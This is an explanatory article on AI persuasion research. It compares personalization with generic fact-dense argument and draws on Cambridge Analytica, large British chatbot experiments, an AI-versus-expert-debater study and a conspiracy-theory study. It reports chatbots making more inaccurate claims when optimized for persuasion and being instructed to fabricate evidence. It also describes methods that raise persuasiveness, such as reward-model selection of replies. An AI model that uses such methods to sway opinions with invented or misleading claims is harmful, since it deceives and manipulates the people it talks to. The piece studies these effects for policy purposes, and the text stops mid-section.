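# What makes AI persuasive: generic argument compared with personalization

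## The question and how persuasion is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can shift a person's opinion on a political issue in one conversation of a few minutes. There are two main explanations. One is personalization, in which the model uses information about the person to fit its case to them. The other is generic argument, in which the model makes a fluent case, full of factual claims, that would move almost anyone. Which is right matters for policy, because limiting what a chatbot may know about its users would remove much of its power to persuade only if that power comes mainly from personalization.

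### The fear of a message made for one person

The worry about personalization predates today's chatbots, and much of it goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 after a scandal over its use of Facebook data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described the scheme in its complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). Researchers at the University of Cambridge had shown that the public pages a person "liked" on Facebook could predict their personality traits. Aleksandr Kogan, who worked in the university's psychology department, adapted an app to use this finding commercially. Some 250,000 to 270,000 people answered survey questions for a few dollars and gave the app access to their Facebook data. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan trained an algorithm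 on the survey answers, used it to score the personalities of friends who had never taken the survey, and matched the scores to US voter records. Cambridge Analytica planned to sell voter profiling and "microtargeting" to campaigns. In December 2019 the FTC found that the company had used deception to collect the data, as the law firm Hunton reported.

It is less clear whether any of this changed votes. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), closed its investigation in October 2020 after reviewing a huge volume of seized material. It found that the company had used mostly off-the-shelf methods. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and the company's own staff had doubts. The ICO could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had used the Facebook-derived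 data. It also found that the company had played no part in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union beyond some early enquiries.

The fear still had scientific backing. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist who pioneered many of the original techniques and never worked for Cambridge Analytica, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that psychological targeting was "effective as a tool of digital mass persuasion". Theory gives some reason to expect such targeting to work. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites the Elaboration Likelihood Model, according to which people think harder about a message that seems relevant to them, and people's trust in members of their own group. A campaign could never have paid staff to write a separate appeal to every voter, but an LLM can write each one for almost nothing.

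### The rival view

Political scientists have long argued over whether facts persuade at all, and *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the two sides. Some scholars hold that people reason to protect their political identity, which would make appeals to the audience's identity and psychology more promising than evidence. Others hold that new information moves people toward the position it supports, largely regardless of their demographics or initial views, so a persuader would have little need to know the audience.

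The crux is how differently people respond to the same message. Suppose a persuader has two arguments, A and B. If A works better than B on everyone, a profile of the recipient is useless, because the right choice is always A. Personalization can pay only if some people respond better to B. More formally, let *e*(*i*, *m*) be the effect of message *m* on person *i*. Then:

- the best generic message achieves the largest value, over all messages *m*, of the average of *e*(*i*, *m*) across people;
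- perfect personalization achieves the average, across people, of each person's own largest *e*(*i*, *m*).

Perfect personalization can never do worse than sending everyone the best single argument, and the gap between their average effects is the most that personalization could add. In an invented example, half of an audience moves 10 points on argument A and 8 on B, and the other half does the reverse. Sending either argument to everyone moves the audience 9 points on average, while perfect matching moves it 10. Matching with a profile that predicted responses no better than chance would also average 9. The gain therefore depends on people responding differently and on data good enough to predict those differences. The ICO's doubts about Cambridge Analytica's models bear on the second condition.

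The evidence on whether personalization makes LLMs more persuasive is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to bodily signals, cites studies in which tailored messages were more persuasive than generic ones, but also large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. In the largest experiment, with about 77,000 participations in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization increased persuasion by an average of less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

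### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one design, and the British study is a good example of it. Participants first rate their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100, and explain their view in their own words. A computer then assigns them at random. Some go into a conversation with an LLM that has instructions to argue for a fixed position, and others into a control group that has no persuasive conversation. In the British study a conversation could last from two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards everyone rates the same statements again. The persuasive effect is

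*effect* = average final rating in the persuasion group − average final rating in the control group,

and researchers usually give it in percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on the 0 to 100 scale.

The control group accounts for drift in people's answers. Somebody who has just written out the reasons for an opinion may rate it differently a few minutes later, even without talking to a chatbot. If the persuasion group's average rises from 48 to 59 while the control group's rises from 48 to 49, the effect is 10 pp, because one of the 11 points would have come anyway. Random assignment is needed because people who choose to debate politics with a chatbot may be easier to persuade than people who don't. The first rating mainly makes the estimate more precise by letting the analyst adjust for where each person began.

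An effect of 10 pp is an average shift in attitude, not the share of people who changed sides. If everyone moves from 30 to 40, the effect is 10 pp and everyone still disagrees. If a fifth of the group moves from 25 to 75 and nobody else moves, the effect is also 10 pp, but 20% have switched. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likens a shift of about this size to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. The effect also depends on where people start. Someone already at 95 can move up by at most five points, so the same chatbot can look less persuasive with a friendly audience than with a hostile one.

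*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) sorts measures of persuasion into attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and notes that some studies instead ask people how persuasive they found a message. This last measure is the least reliable because it can overstate real influence. Caffier and colleagues gave each participant a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among six charities, and also asked how convincing each charity's appeal was. Donations and ratings were only moderately correlated (0.34 in one experiment and 0.38 in the other), so the messages people rate as persuasive are not always the ones that lead them to give.

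### Splitting an effect in two

For a personalized message, the measured effect has two parts:

personalized − control = (best generic − control) + (personalized − best generic).

The first bracket is the effect of a good argument written with no knowledge of the recipient, and the second is the gain from personalizing it. The generic message has to be the best one available, because a careless one makes the gain from personalizing look large. A fair test uses the same model and instructions for both messages and removes only the information about the recipient from the generic one. Caffier and colleagues did this with their AI-written appeals by leaving out the sentence specifying whom to write for.

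Many well-known results come from a different comparison. The invented numbers below show why that is a problem. They give the average final opinion in each of five randomly assigned groups, under two scenarios.

| What the group received | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | 50 |
| Message by a human writer | 56 | 56 |
| AI message personalized for somebody else | 51 | 51 |
| Best generic AI message | 59 | 52 |
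| AI message personalized for the recipient | 60 | 60 |

In both worlds, the personalized message beats no message by 10 points, the human writer by 4 and the mismatched message by 9. A researcher who ran only those comparisons could not tell the two worlds apart, even though personalization adds 1 point in World A and 8 in World B. In World A, the personalized message beats the human's because of the AI's general skill, since the AI's generic message also beats the human's. It beats the mismatched message mostly because addressing people as somebody they are not makes a message less persuasive.

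Published findings show each of these problems. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given demographic facts about its opponent, out-persuaded a human in roughly two-thirds of trials. Taken alone, that result compares AI with a human and does not isolate the effect of personalization. The wider literature comparing AI with human persuaders does not help much either. Hölbling and colleagues pooled twelve estimates and found no overall difference, but only one of the twelve involved personalization. An article in Scientific American describes Facebook advertising studies on more than 3.5 million people in which psychologically tailored adverts drew 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than "mismatched or unpersonalized messages". That phrase combines the comparison with mismatched messages and the comparison with unpersonalized ones, which the table lists separately.

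Caffier and colleagues sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. They showed each person appeals written for their own group (personalized), for a contrasting group (mismatched) and for no particular group (generic). In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalized appeals raised more money than mismatched ones but not significantly more than generic ones, much as in World A. In the second, with 642 people, personalized appeals drew 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic and 11.0% for mismatched appeals. The AI-written appeals were the same in both experiments, but the second used new human writers, who this time wrote for people like themselves. That may or may not explain the change.

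### Four features of a persuasive message

Three features of generic argument might explain its effect. Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims a chatbot makes in a conversation, whether true or false. If the chatbot is arguing for a new tram line, one such claim might be "the line would carry 30,000 people a day". Apparent evidence is anything that makes a claim look supported, such as a named source or a precise statistic. Adding "according to the transport ministry" makes the passenger figure look more credible, even if the ministry never published it. Confident tone is wording that expresses certainty, such as "will cut traffic" instead of "would probably cut traffic".

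The fourth candidate is personalization, which means adapting what the chatbot says, or how it says it, to information about the recipient. For example, a chatbot might focus on the school run when talking to a parent of young children. Even a chatbot without a profile responds to what the person types, so the distinction between personalized and generic conversations is slightly unclear. In experiments that compare the two, it usually means that one model received information about the person in advance and the other did not.

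These features tend to occur together. A model instructed to use more facts will often also include more statistics and name more sources, and it may sound more confident. A correlation between one feature and persuasion is therefore weak evidence that the feature causes persuasion, unless an experiment varies that feature and holds the others constant.

Personalization also differs from targeting, which means choosing who receives a message without changing what it says. The popular term "microtargeting" covers both, and much of what made Cambridge Analytica notorious was targeting. The ICO found that the company used its scores to identify clusters of similar people whom campaigns could reach with advertising. Targeting can raise a message's average effect among recipients. If half the public would move 12 points on a message and the other half 4, sending it to everyone yields an average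 of 8, and sending it only to the first half yields 12. An experiment that compares personalized and generic messages in one fixed pool of participants cannot detect this gain, so a small benefit from personalization is not evidence about the value of targeting.

### The argument in four premises

The case for shifting attention from personal data to the argument itself runs as follows:

1. Generic AI argument moves people substantially.
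2. Personalization adds little to it.
3. Both of these hold in the settings where influence does harm.
4. Safeguards should aim at whatever produces most of the effect.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. The first would be false if the shifts in ratings were largely an artefact, for instance because participants guessed what result the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. The second is based on the profiles that experimenters have tried so far. The most detailed profile in the British study contained a person's starting opinion, their written reasons for it, and nine demographic and political details. A company with years of someone's private messages would have far more information about them.

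The experiments help least with the third premise. Their participants are paid for their attention, and Simon argues that getting people's attention is the hard part outside the laboratory. Harm may also occur in settings quite unlike a nine-minute chat about public policy. Simon's worries include scams, cults and dangerous health decisions, where the persuader may have weeks to learn about one victim.

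The fourth premise is a policy judgment that no experiment could settle. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an effect as small as the one they found for personalization can matter when it reaches enough people. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. If factual claims produce most of the effect, a safeguard aimed at the largest cause could also restrict accurate information without restricting a smaller cause that deceives people more.

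## The number of factual claims

The number of factual claims a chatbot made was the best predictor Hackenburg and colleagues found of how much it would persuade people. Their British study, which *Science* published in December 2025, compared how model size, training, instructions and information about the person affected a chatbot's persuasiveness. A later study by some of the same researchers came closer to testing whether the claims themselves persuade, by slowing a chatbot down until it could argue no faster than a human.

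### The British study

The study's three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and used 19 language models. The smallest had half a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest were commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. Newer models have since overtaken all 19.

Each conversation concerned one of 707 policy positions, some left-leaning and some right-leaning, on subjects from nuclear power to school funding. One was that Britain should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. Each participant's rating combined their answers on whether they supported the position, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. Most of the control group also talked to a chatbot, but about dogs, e-books or some other non-political subject, so the measured effect isn't just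 the result of having chatted with an AI.

Some descriptions of the study give 76,977 participants and others about 42,000. The three experiments had 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants, which add up to 76,977, but many people took part in more than one. Counting each account on Prolific, the recruitment website, only once leaves 42,357 people. Hackenburg and colleagues gave only the larger number in their July 2025 preprint, but the published version gives both. Repeat participants may have been warier of a persuasive chatbot than newcomers, but random assignment spreads them evenly across the groups being compared.

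### Eight instructions

In most of the persuasive conversations, the model received one of eight written instructions (prompts) at random. Six described a strategy from research on political persuasion, one let the model use any mix of those strategies, and the basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. The table compares the other seven with the basic instruction. Its last two columns come from the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

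| Instruction | What the model had to do | Effect relative to basic, all experiments (pp) | Effect relative to basic, third experiment (pp) | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with facts and evidence the person is unlikely to know | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Switch freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
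| Norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Tell emotional stories about individuals | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | Tie the position to the person's own moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views first, then argue | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

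The models moved people by an average of 8.34 percentage points with the basic instruction and 10.60 points with the information instruction, which is 27% more.

Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which both try to fit the argument to the listener, did significantly worse than the basic instruction. A model using moral reframing might present carbon cuts to a patriotic listener as a way to stop depending on foreign gas. Deep canvassing, which comes from door-to-door campaigning, starts with open questions and careful listening. If fitting the argument to the listener were the main source of persuasion, both strategies should have ranked near the top.

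These strategies may still work when people use them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI may be especially bad at them, for example because people see it as less empathic than a human. The format may also have hurt deep canvassing, since a model that spends its early turns asking questions has fewer of its ten turns left for arguing. The models seem to have followed their instructions. The researchers had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations for the presence of each strategy, and under every instruction the matching strategy scored highest, but no human checked those grades.

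### Training and size

Anyone can write an instruction. Post-training, which means further training after a model's initial training on text, takes more skill and data. The researchers' most successful method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. They made it by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, until it could read an unfinished conversation and predict how far the person would move by the end. In later experiments, each turn then went like this:

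1. The participant sends a message.
2. The chatbot writes 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment).
3. The reward model scores each candidate for how persuasive it is likely to be.
4. The participant sees only the candidate with the highest score.

The reward model selects among the chatbot's candidate replies without changing the chatbot itself. This selection raised the average effect of two Llama models, which Meta lets anyone download and modify, by 2.32 pp from a baseline of 7.3 pp. The smaller Llama's effect rose 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 pp, which matched OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 pp on average, possibly because their candidate replies were so similar that the reward model had little to choose between. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment added only 0.26 pp,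 which could easily be chance.

Larger models were also more persuasive. The researchers measured size by the computation used in a model's initial training, and each tenfold increase added about 1.59 pp. Among models they had post-trained identically, the gain was 1.83 pp. Among commercial models, whose developers use different and undisclosed methods, the researchers found no reliable relation between size and persuasion.

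The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers assumed that the two were equally large. On their fitted line, a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.19 points. As far as anyone outside the company knows, OpenAI hadn't set out to make the model more persuasive, so a change in post-training can apparently raise persuasiveness as a side effect.

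Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 pp on average, and by no more than 1 pp for any method in any experiment. The average gains from the information instruction, the reward model and a tenfold increase in computation were all larger. A persuader can also combine the methods. The researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness, based on their mix of model, training, instruction and personalization. These conversations moved people by 15.9 pp on average, compared with 9.4 pp for all conversations, and by 26.1 pp among people who had disagreed at the start. They also contained four times as many factual claims, 22.5 compared with 5.6.

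### Counting claims

The researchers had GPT-4o list every checkable statement in each chatbot message, leaving out obvious ones. It found 466,769 claims in about 669,000 messages, so many messages contained none. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages. The average of their two counts had a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's count, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by 0.30 percentage points per extra claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99 (0.05 to 0.99 in the preprint), so the true correlation could be almost zero or almost perfect. The interval is this wide, even with tens of thousands of participants, because the calculation compares only eight strategies. The estimate of 0.30 percentage points per claim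 depends on the same eight strategies, although it looks more precise.

Participants' own ratings gave a similar result. After each conversation, they rated how much they felt they had learned. Across the strategies, these ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with persuasion (interval 0.55 to 1.00). This makes it less likely that the original result came from the way GPT-4o counts claims.

Besides the eight strategies, the researchers analyzed every combination of model, training, instruction and personalization in the study. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across these combinations, and 75% among commercial models. These percentages describe differences between kinds of chatbot and don't explain why the same chatbot persuaded one person but not another.

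### Why this isn't proof of cause

Random assignment shows that the information instruction made the models more persuasive, but it can't show that the claims were the reason. The experiments didn't randomize the number of claims, and under the same instruction the model also had to explain complex facts simply, use analogies, correct common misconceptions, and cite studies and experts. Any of these could have persuaded people. We can rule out longer conversations, because in the third experiment models following the information instruction sent six or seven messages per conversation, while models doing deep canvassing sent seven or eight.

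In some of the study's results, more claims did not mean more persuasion. In the third experiment, the norms instruction produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic one (12.0 compared with 4.3) but was slightly less persuasive. A claim that most of your neighbours support a policy can be checked, but it gives you no reason to think that the policy would work. In the opening conversations of the first experiment, the debate instruction was at least as persuasive as the information instruction, though it produced fewer claims (5.7 compared with 8.9).

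The four commercial models in the third experiment also differed greatly in how much more persuasive they became per extra claim. The last column below divides each model's gain in persuasion from the information instruction by the number of extra claims it made.

| Model | Claims: other instructions | Claims: information instruction | Effect: other instructions (pp) | Effect: information instruction (pp) | Gain per extra claim (pp) |
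|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 10.4 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 | 27.8 | 11.8 | 15.4 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 0.36 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 35.3 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 0.13 |

Grok-3 made the most claims under both kinds of instruction, but it was clearly less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. Its claims were also the least accurate among the four models. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

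The reward model's success is also hard to explain by the number of claims. It added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which at 0.30 pp per claim would account for about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. Most of the gain presumably came from something else, such as choosing better claims or stating them more clearly.

### AI against expert humans

A stronger test would keep a chatbot's strategy the same and limit how much it can say. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, revised November 2026) included such a test in a larger comparison of AI and human persuaders. The researchers used more recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and told them all to persuade with information, the instruction that had worked best in the British study.

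The design was much the same as before, with ten British policy positions. This time the persuader was either an AI or a human, and the researchers didn't tell people which they had. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody could copy and paste, which kept human persuaders from pasting in AI-written text but also made them type out any arguments they had prepared.

The researchers tried hard to recruit persuasive humans. Before the main experiment, they held a four-round tournament among 1,154 people from Prolific and selected 87 of the best persuaders. For comparison, they also recruited 132 ordinary people from Prolific without selecting for skill. The third group was 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues for the whole study and had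 about eight hours of paid preparation. A separate experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performer in every group except the ordinary people won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
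| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. Even the best individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

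The last row of the table shows a second attempt by 43 of the debaters, after eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had persuaded people, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Their messages were then 19% longer, and they made 54% more claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 pp, which could be chance.

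Most of the humans argued differently from the AI. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the humans' fact-based ones, and they were 6.0 pp less persuasive than the AI's. In the British study, similar strategies had done no better than the basic instruction when a chatbot used them, which left open whether humans would do better with them. These results give little sign that they do, although the persuaders chose their own strategies, so the comparison isn't randomized.

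### Slowing the AI down

The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. To test whether the AI's longer, faster replies explained its lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a group of conversations in which it had to write about as much as a debater and wait about as long before replying.

The waiting was easy to arrange, but models are bad at writing to a set length. The researchers therefore adjusted the requested length every day so that the average would come out right by the end. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the conversations already collected, the length to request next is

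*target* = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose the debaters average 51 words per message and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the conversations. Its target for the rest becomes (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, to offset the earlier excess. The slowed AI ended up averaging 55 words per message and 92 seconds per reply.

The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The effect fell by 4.2 pp (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5), and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 pp, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the slowed AI had almost exactly as many turns as before, so people giving up sooner doesn't explain the lost advantage.

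This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers assigned the restriction at random. But the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims at once, so any of the three could have caused the loss. A long message may look authoritative whatever it contains, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of objections.

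Several other findings also suggest that factual claims help explain the AI's persuasiveness. When the AI was slowed, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the AI had understood them fell by only 6 or 7. When the researchers included both the number of words and the number of claims in a statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly linked to persuasion. Wording that signals conviction did not explain why the AI was more persuasive than humans.

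The figures also suggest that persuasion depends on the total number of claims rather than their density. The slowed AI made one claim for every 30 words, compared with roughly one for every 50 at full speed, yet it persuaded less.

The number of claims can't be the only factor, though. The debaters' 54% increase after coaching was only about 1.6 claims per conversation, which implies a rise from roughly three to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and did no better, so the coached debaters were more effective per claim. They may have chosen their claims better, or had other skills that the AI lacked. An experiment to isolate the effect of the claims would have to keep the length and speed of messages the same and vary only the number of factual claims.

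### Diminishing returns

Slowing the AI removed about 25 claims per conversation. At the British study's rate of 0.30 pp per claim, this should have reduced the persuasive effect by roughly 25 × 0.30 = 7.5 pp, but the effect fell by only 4.2 pp. The simplest explanation is that an extra claim adds less when the conversation already contains many.

Such a pattern could arise if each doubling of the number of claims added the same amount to the effect. Going from 37 claims to 12 halves the number about 1.6 times, so each halving would reduce the effect by 4.2 / 1.6, or about 2.6 pp. On that curve, one more claim adds about 0.3 pp when a conversation has 12 claims, but only 0.1 pp when it has 37. The 0.30 pp from the British study would then be a reasonable average for conversations with a moderate number of claims, but much too high for a chatbot that makes as many claims as it can.

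This calculation is only indicative, because the studies used different models and issues, and because it attributes the whole loss to the missing claims, when some of it may have come from the shorter messages or the waiting. But Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar curve within their own data. When they plotted persuasion against the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, a straight line accounted for 89% of the variation between 13 groups of human and AI conversations.

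The curve also makes the coaching result less surprising. A 54% increase in claims is about 0.6 of a doubling, which at 2.6 pp per doubling would mean a gain of 1.6 pp. The debaters' measured gain was 1.0 pp, with an interval of −0.5 to 2.5, so the experiment was too small to distinguish a gain of that size from none.

### Three explanations

Even if AI is more persuasive when it makes more factual claims, it isn't clear why. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations and say their data can't distinguish between them.

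The effects of individual claims may add up. Someone who hears that a tram line would carry 30,000 people a day, shorten the trip to the hospital and cost less than a new road has three reasons to support it, and each may increase their support a little. Later claims would add less if they repeated earlier ones or if the persuader used the best ones first.

Alternatively, a long list may be more likely to include something that suits the listener. One person may care about the hospital trip and another about the cost. A chatbot that mentions both can address either concern without information about the listener.

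Alternatively, the number of claims may itself be persuasive. Most people can't evaluate 37 claims in 14 minutes, so they may conclude that a position with so much evidence behind it is probably right. The content of any particular claim would then hardly matter.

The idea that a long list is more likely to suit the listener matters most for the debate about personalization, because it suggests that volume could replace it. An invented example shows how. Suppose that each claim has a probability *p* of being one that suits the listener, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* claims does so is

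1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Let *p* be 0.10 for a generic claim, and suppose that personalization raises it to 0.15.

| Number of claims | Chance of at least one hit, generic | Chance of at least one hit, personalized |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 39% |
| 6 | 47% | 62% |
| 12 | 72% | 86% |
| 25 | 93% | 98% |
| 37 | 98% | 99.8% |

A persuader who makes three claims can raise the chance of at least one hit from 27% to 39% by personalizing them. Making 25 generic claims instead raises it to 93%, without any information about the listener, and personalization can then add little. Personalization would be most useful to a persuader who makes about 5 to 15 claims, including an AI slowed to human speed. The example favors long lists because it assumes that one hit is enough and that misses do no harm.

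This is one possible reason personalization added so little in the British study, but not a very convincing one. Conversations there averaged only 5.6 claims, and in the example personalization could still help a lot with six. If the example is roughly right, the profiles in that study can't have made each claim much more likely to suit the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that people respond to the same messages in much the same way, so personalization would add little to a message of any length.

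Experiments could distinguish between these possibilities. If long lists work because they are likely to include a claim that persuades each reader, personalization should help more in a message with three claims than in one with 30. If people respond alike, personalization should help little in either. If the number of claims itself persuades people, adding weak or irrelevant claims to a short message should increase its persuasiveness almost as much as adding good ones.

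## Whether the claims need to be true

A chatbot that makes many factual claims might persuade people because its evidence is good or because the evidence only looks good. Counting the claims doesn't show which, because the count includes both true and false ones.

Suppose a chatbot says that a new tram line would carry 30,000 people a day. The claim is accurate if that is the transport ministry's forecast and false if the forecast is 12,000, but someone who hasn't read the forecast can't tell which. The chatbot could also say, truthfully, that a similar line in another city cut car traffic by a tenth in its first year, but leave out that the traffic came back in the second. Researchers call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Someone checking the claims one at a time would catch the false passenger figure but not the misleading traffic figure.

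### How the British study scored accuracy

The British study produced far too many claims for people to check, so Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. It rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, with a short justification and links to its sources, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate. The two professional fact-checkers who had counted the claims in 198 messages also rated those claims' accuracy. The average of their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.88).

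This is close agreement, but a correlation only shows that the model and the fact-checkers ranked messages similarly. A model that rated everything ten points too high would have the same correlation. Differences between chatbots are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check doesn't show how well the scoring worked on messages from other models.

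### More persuasive and less accurate

Overall, the scoring model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Among models that the researchers had post-trained identically, larger ones were more accurate, but accuracy varied much more among commercial models. In the second experiment, over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a small Llama model. For GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older, the share was about 13 percentage points lower.

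The information instruction, which had persuaded people most, made the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. The March 2025 GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version but 12.5 points less accurate. In the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

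These comparisons don't show that false claims made the model more persuasive, because the number of true claims rose too. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, combining accuracy rates with claim counts gives roughly 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate claims per conversation under the information instruction, compared with 7 accurate and 2 inaccurate under the other instructions.

### A chatbot told to fabricate

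Persuasion and inaccuracy might rise together for two plausible reasons. False claims could themselves make an argument more persuasive, because a model that is free to invent evidence can invent exactly what the argument needs. They could also be a by-product of volume, because a model that has to produce 30 facts may run out of ones it can state reliably and fill in the rest with guesses.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether claims need to be true to persuade in their second experiment, by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary information instruction. The persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.157).

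The result is only weak evidence that the false claims are a by-product, because the instruction hardly changed what the model did. If a conversation contains ten claims, an increase of 2.5 percentage points means one extra false claim every four conversations. Even if a false claim persuaded people twice as well as a true one, the experiment would have been much too small to detect the difference.

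The researchers' other test is more informative because it covers every kind of chatbot in the study. They fitted an equation of the form

*average shift in opinion* = *a* + *b* × (total claims) + *c* × (inaccurate claims).

With the total number of claims held constant, *c* measures the effect of replacing an accurate claim with an inaccurate one. It should be positive if false claims persuade better than true ones, but it was not significantly positive in any of the three experiments. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate, with no clear change in persuasiveness. Apparently, a persuader doesn't need false claims and produces them mainly because it makes so many claims.

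That is only partly reassuring. If *c* is close to zero, true claims have no advantage over false ones either.

### What listeners notice

The later comparison of AI with expert humans gives more direct evidence that listeners don't favor true claims. Across its 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If false claims had no effect, leaving them out should have improved the prediction.

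Thirteen groups is a small sample, and measurement error could explain part of the gap. Judging whether claims are accurate introduces errors that counting them does not, so the number of accurate claims would predict persuasion somewhat less well than the total number of claims even if truth mattered. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and equally associated with a feeling of having learned a lot.

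Participants also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between these ratings and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, so the rate of false claims accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers paid participants for their time, not for catching errors, and people with more at stake might check more carefully. But few people have a reason to fact-check an ordinary chat about politics either.

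### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Reasonable people can disagree about most of the British policy positions, so both sides can cite good evidence. Conspiracy theories are a harder test because most are false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The paper appeared in January 2026, with a revision in July.

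Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, described it in their own words, and rated their belief in a one-sentence version from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. People typically sent four or five messages before rating their belief again. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. A web-search model rated 91% of the participants' theories as false and only 2% as true.

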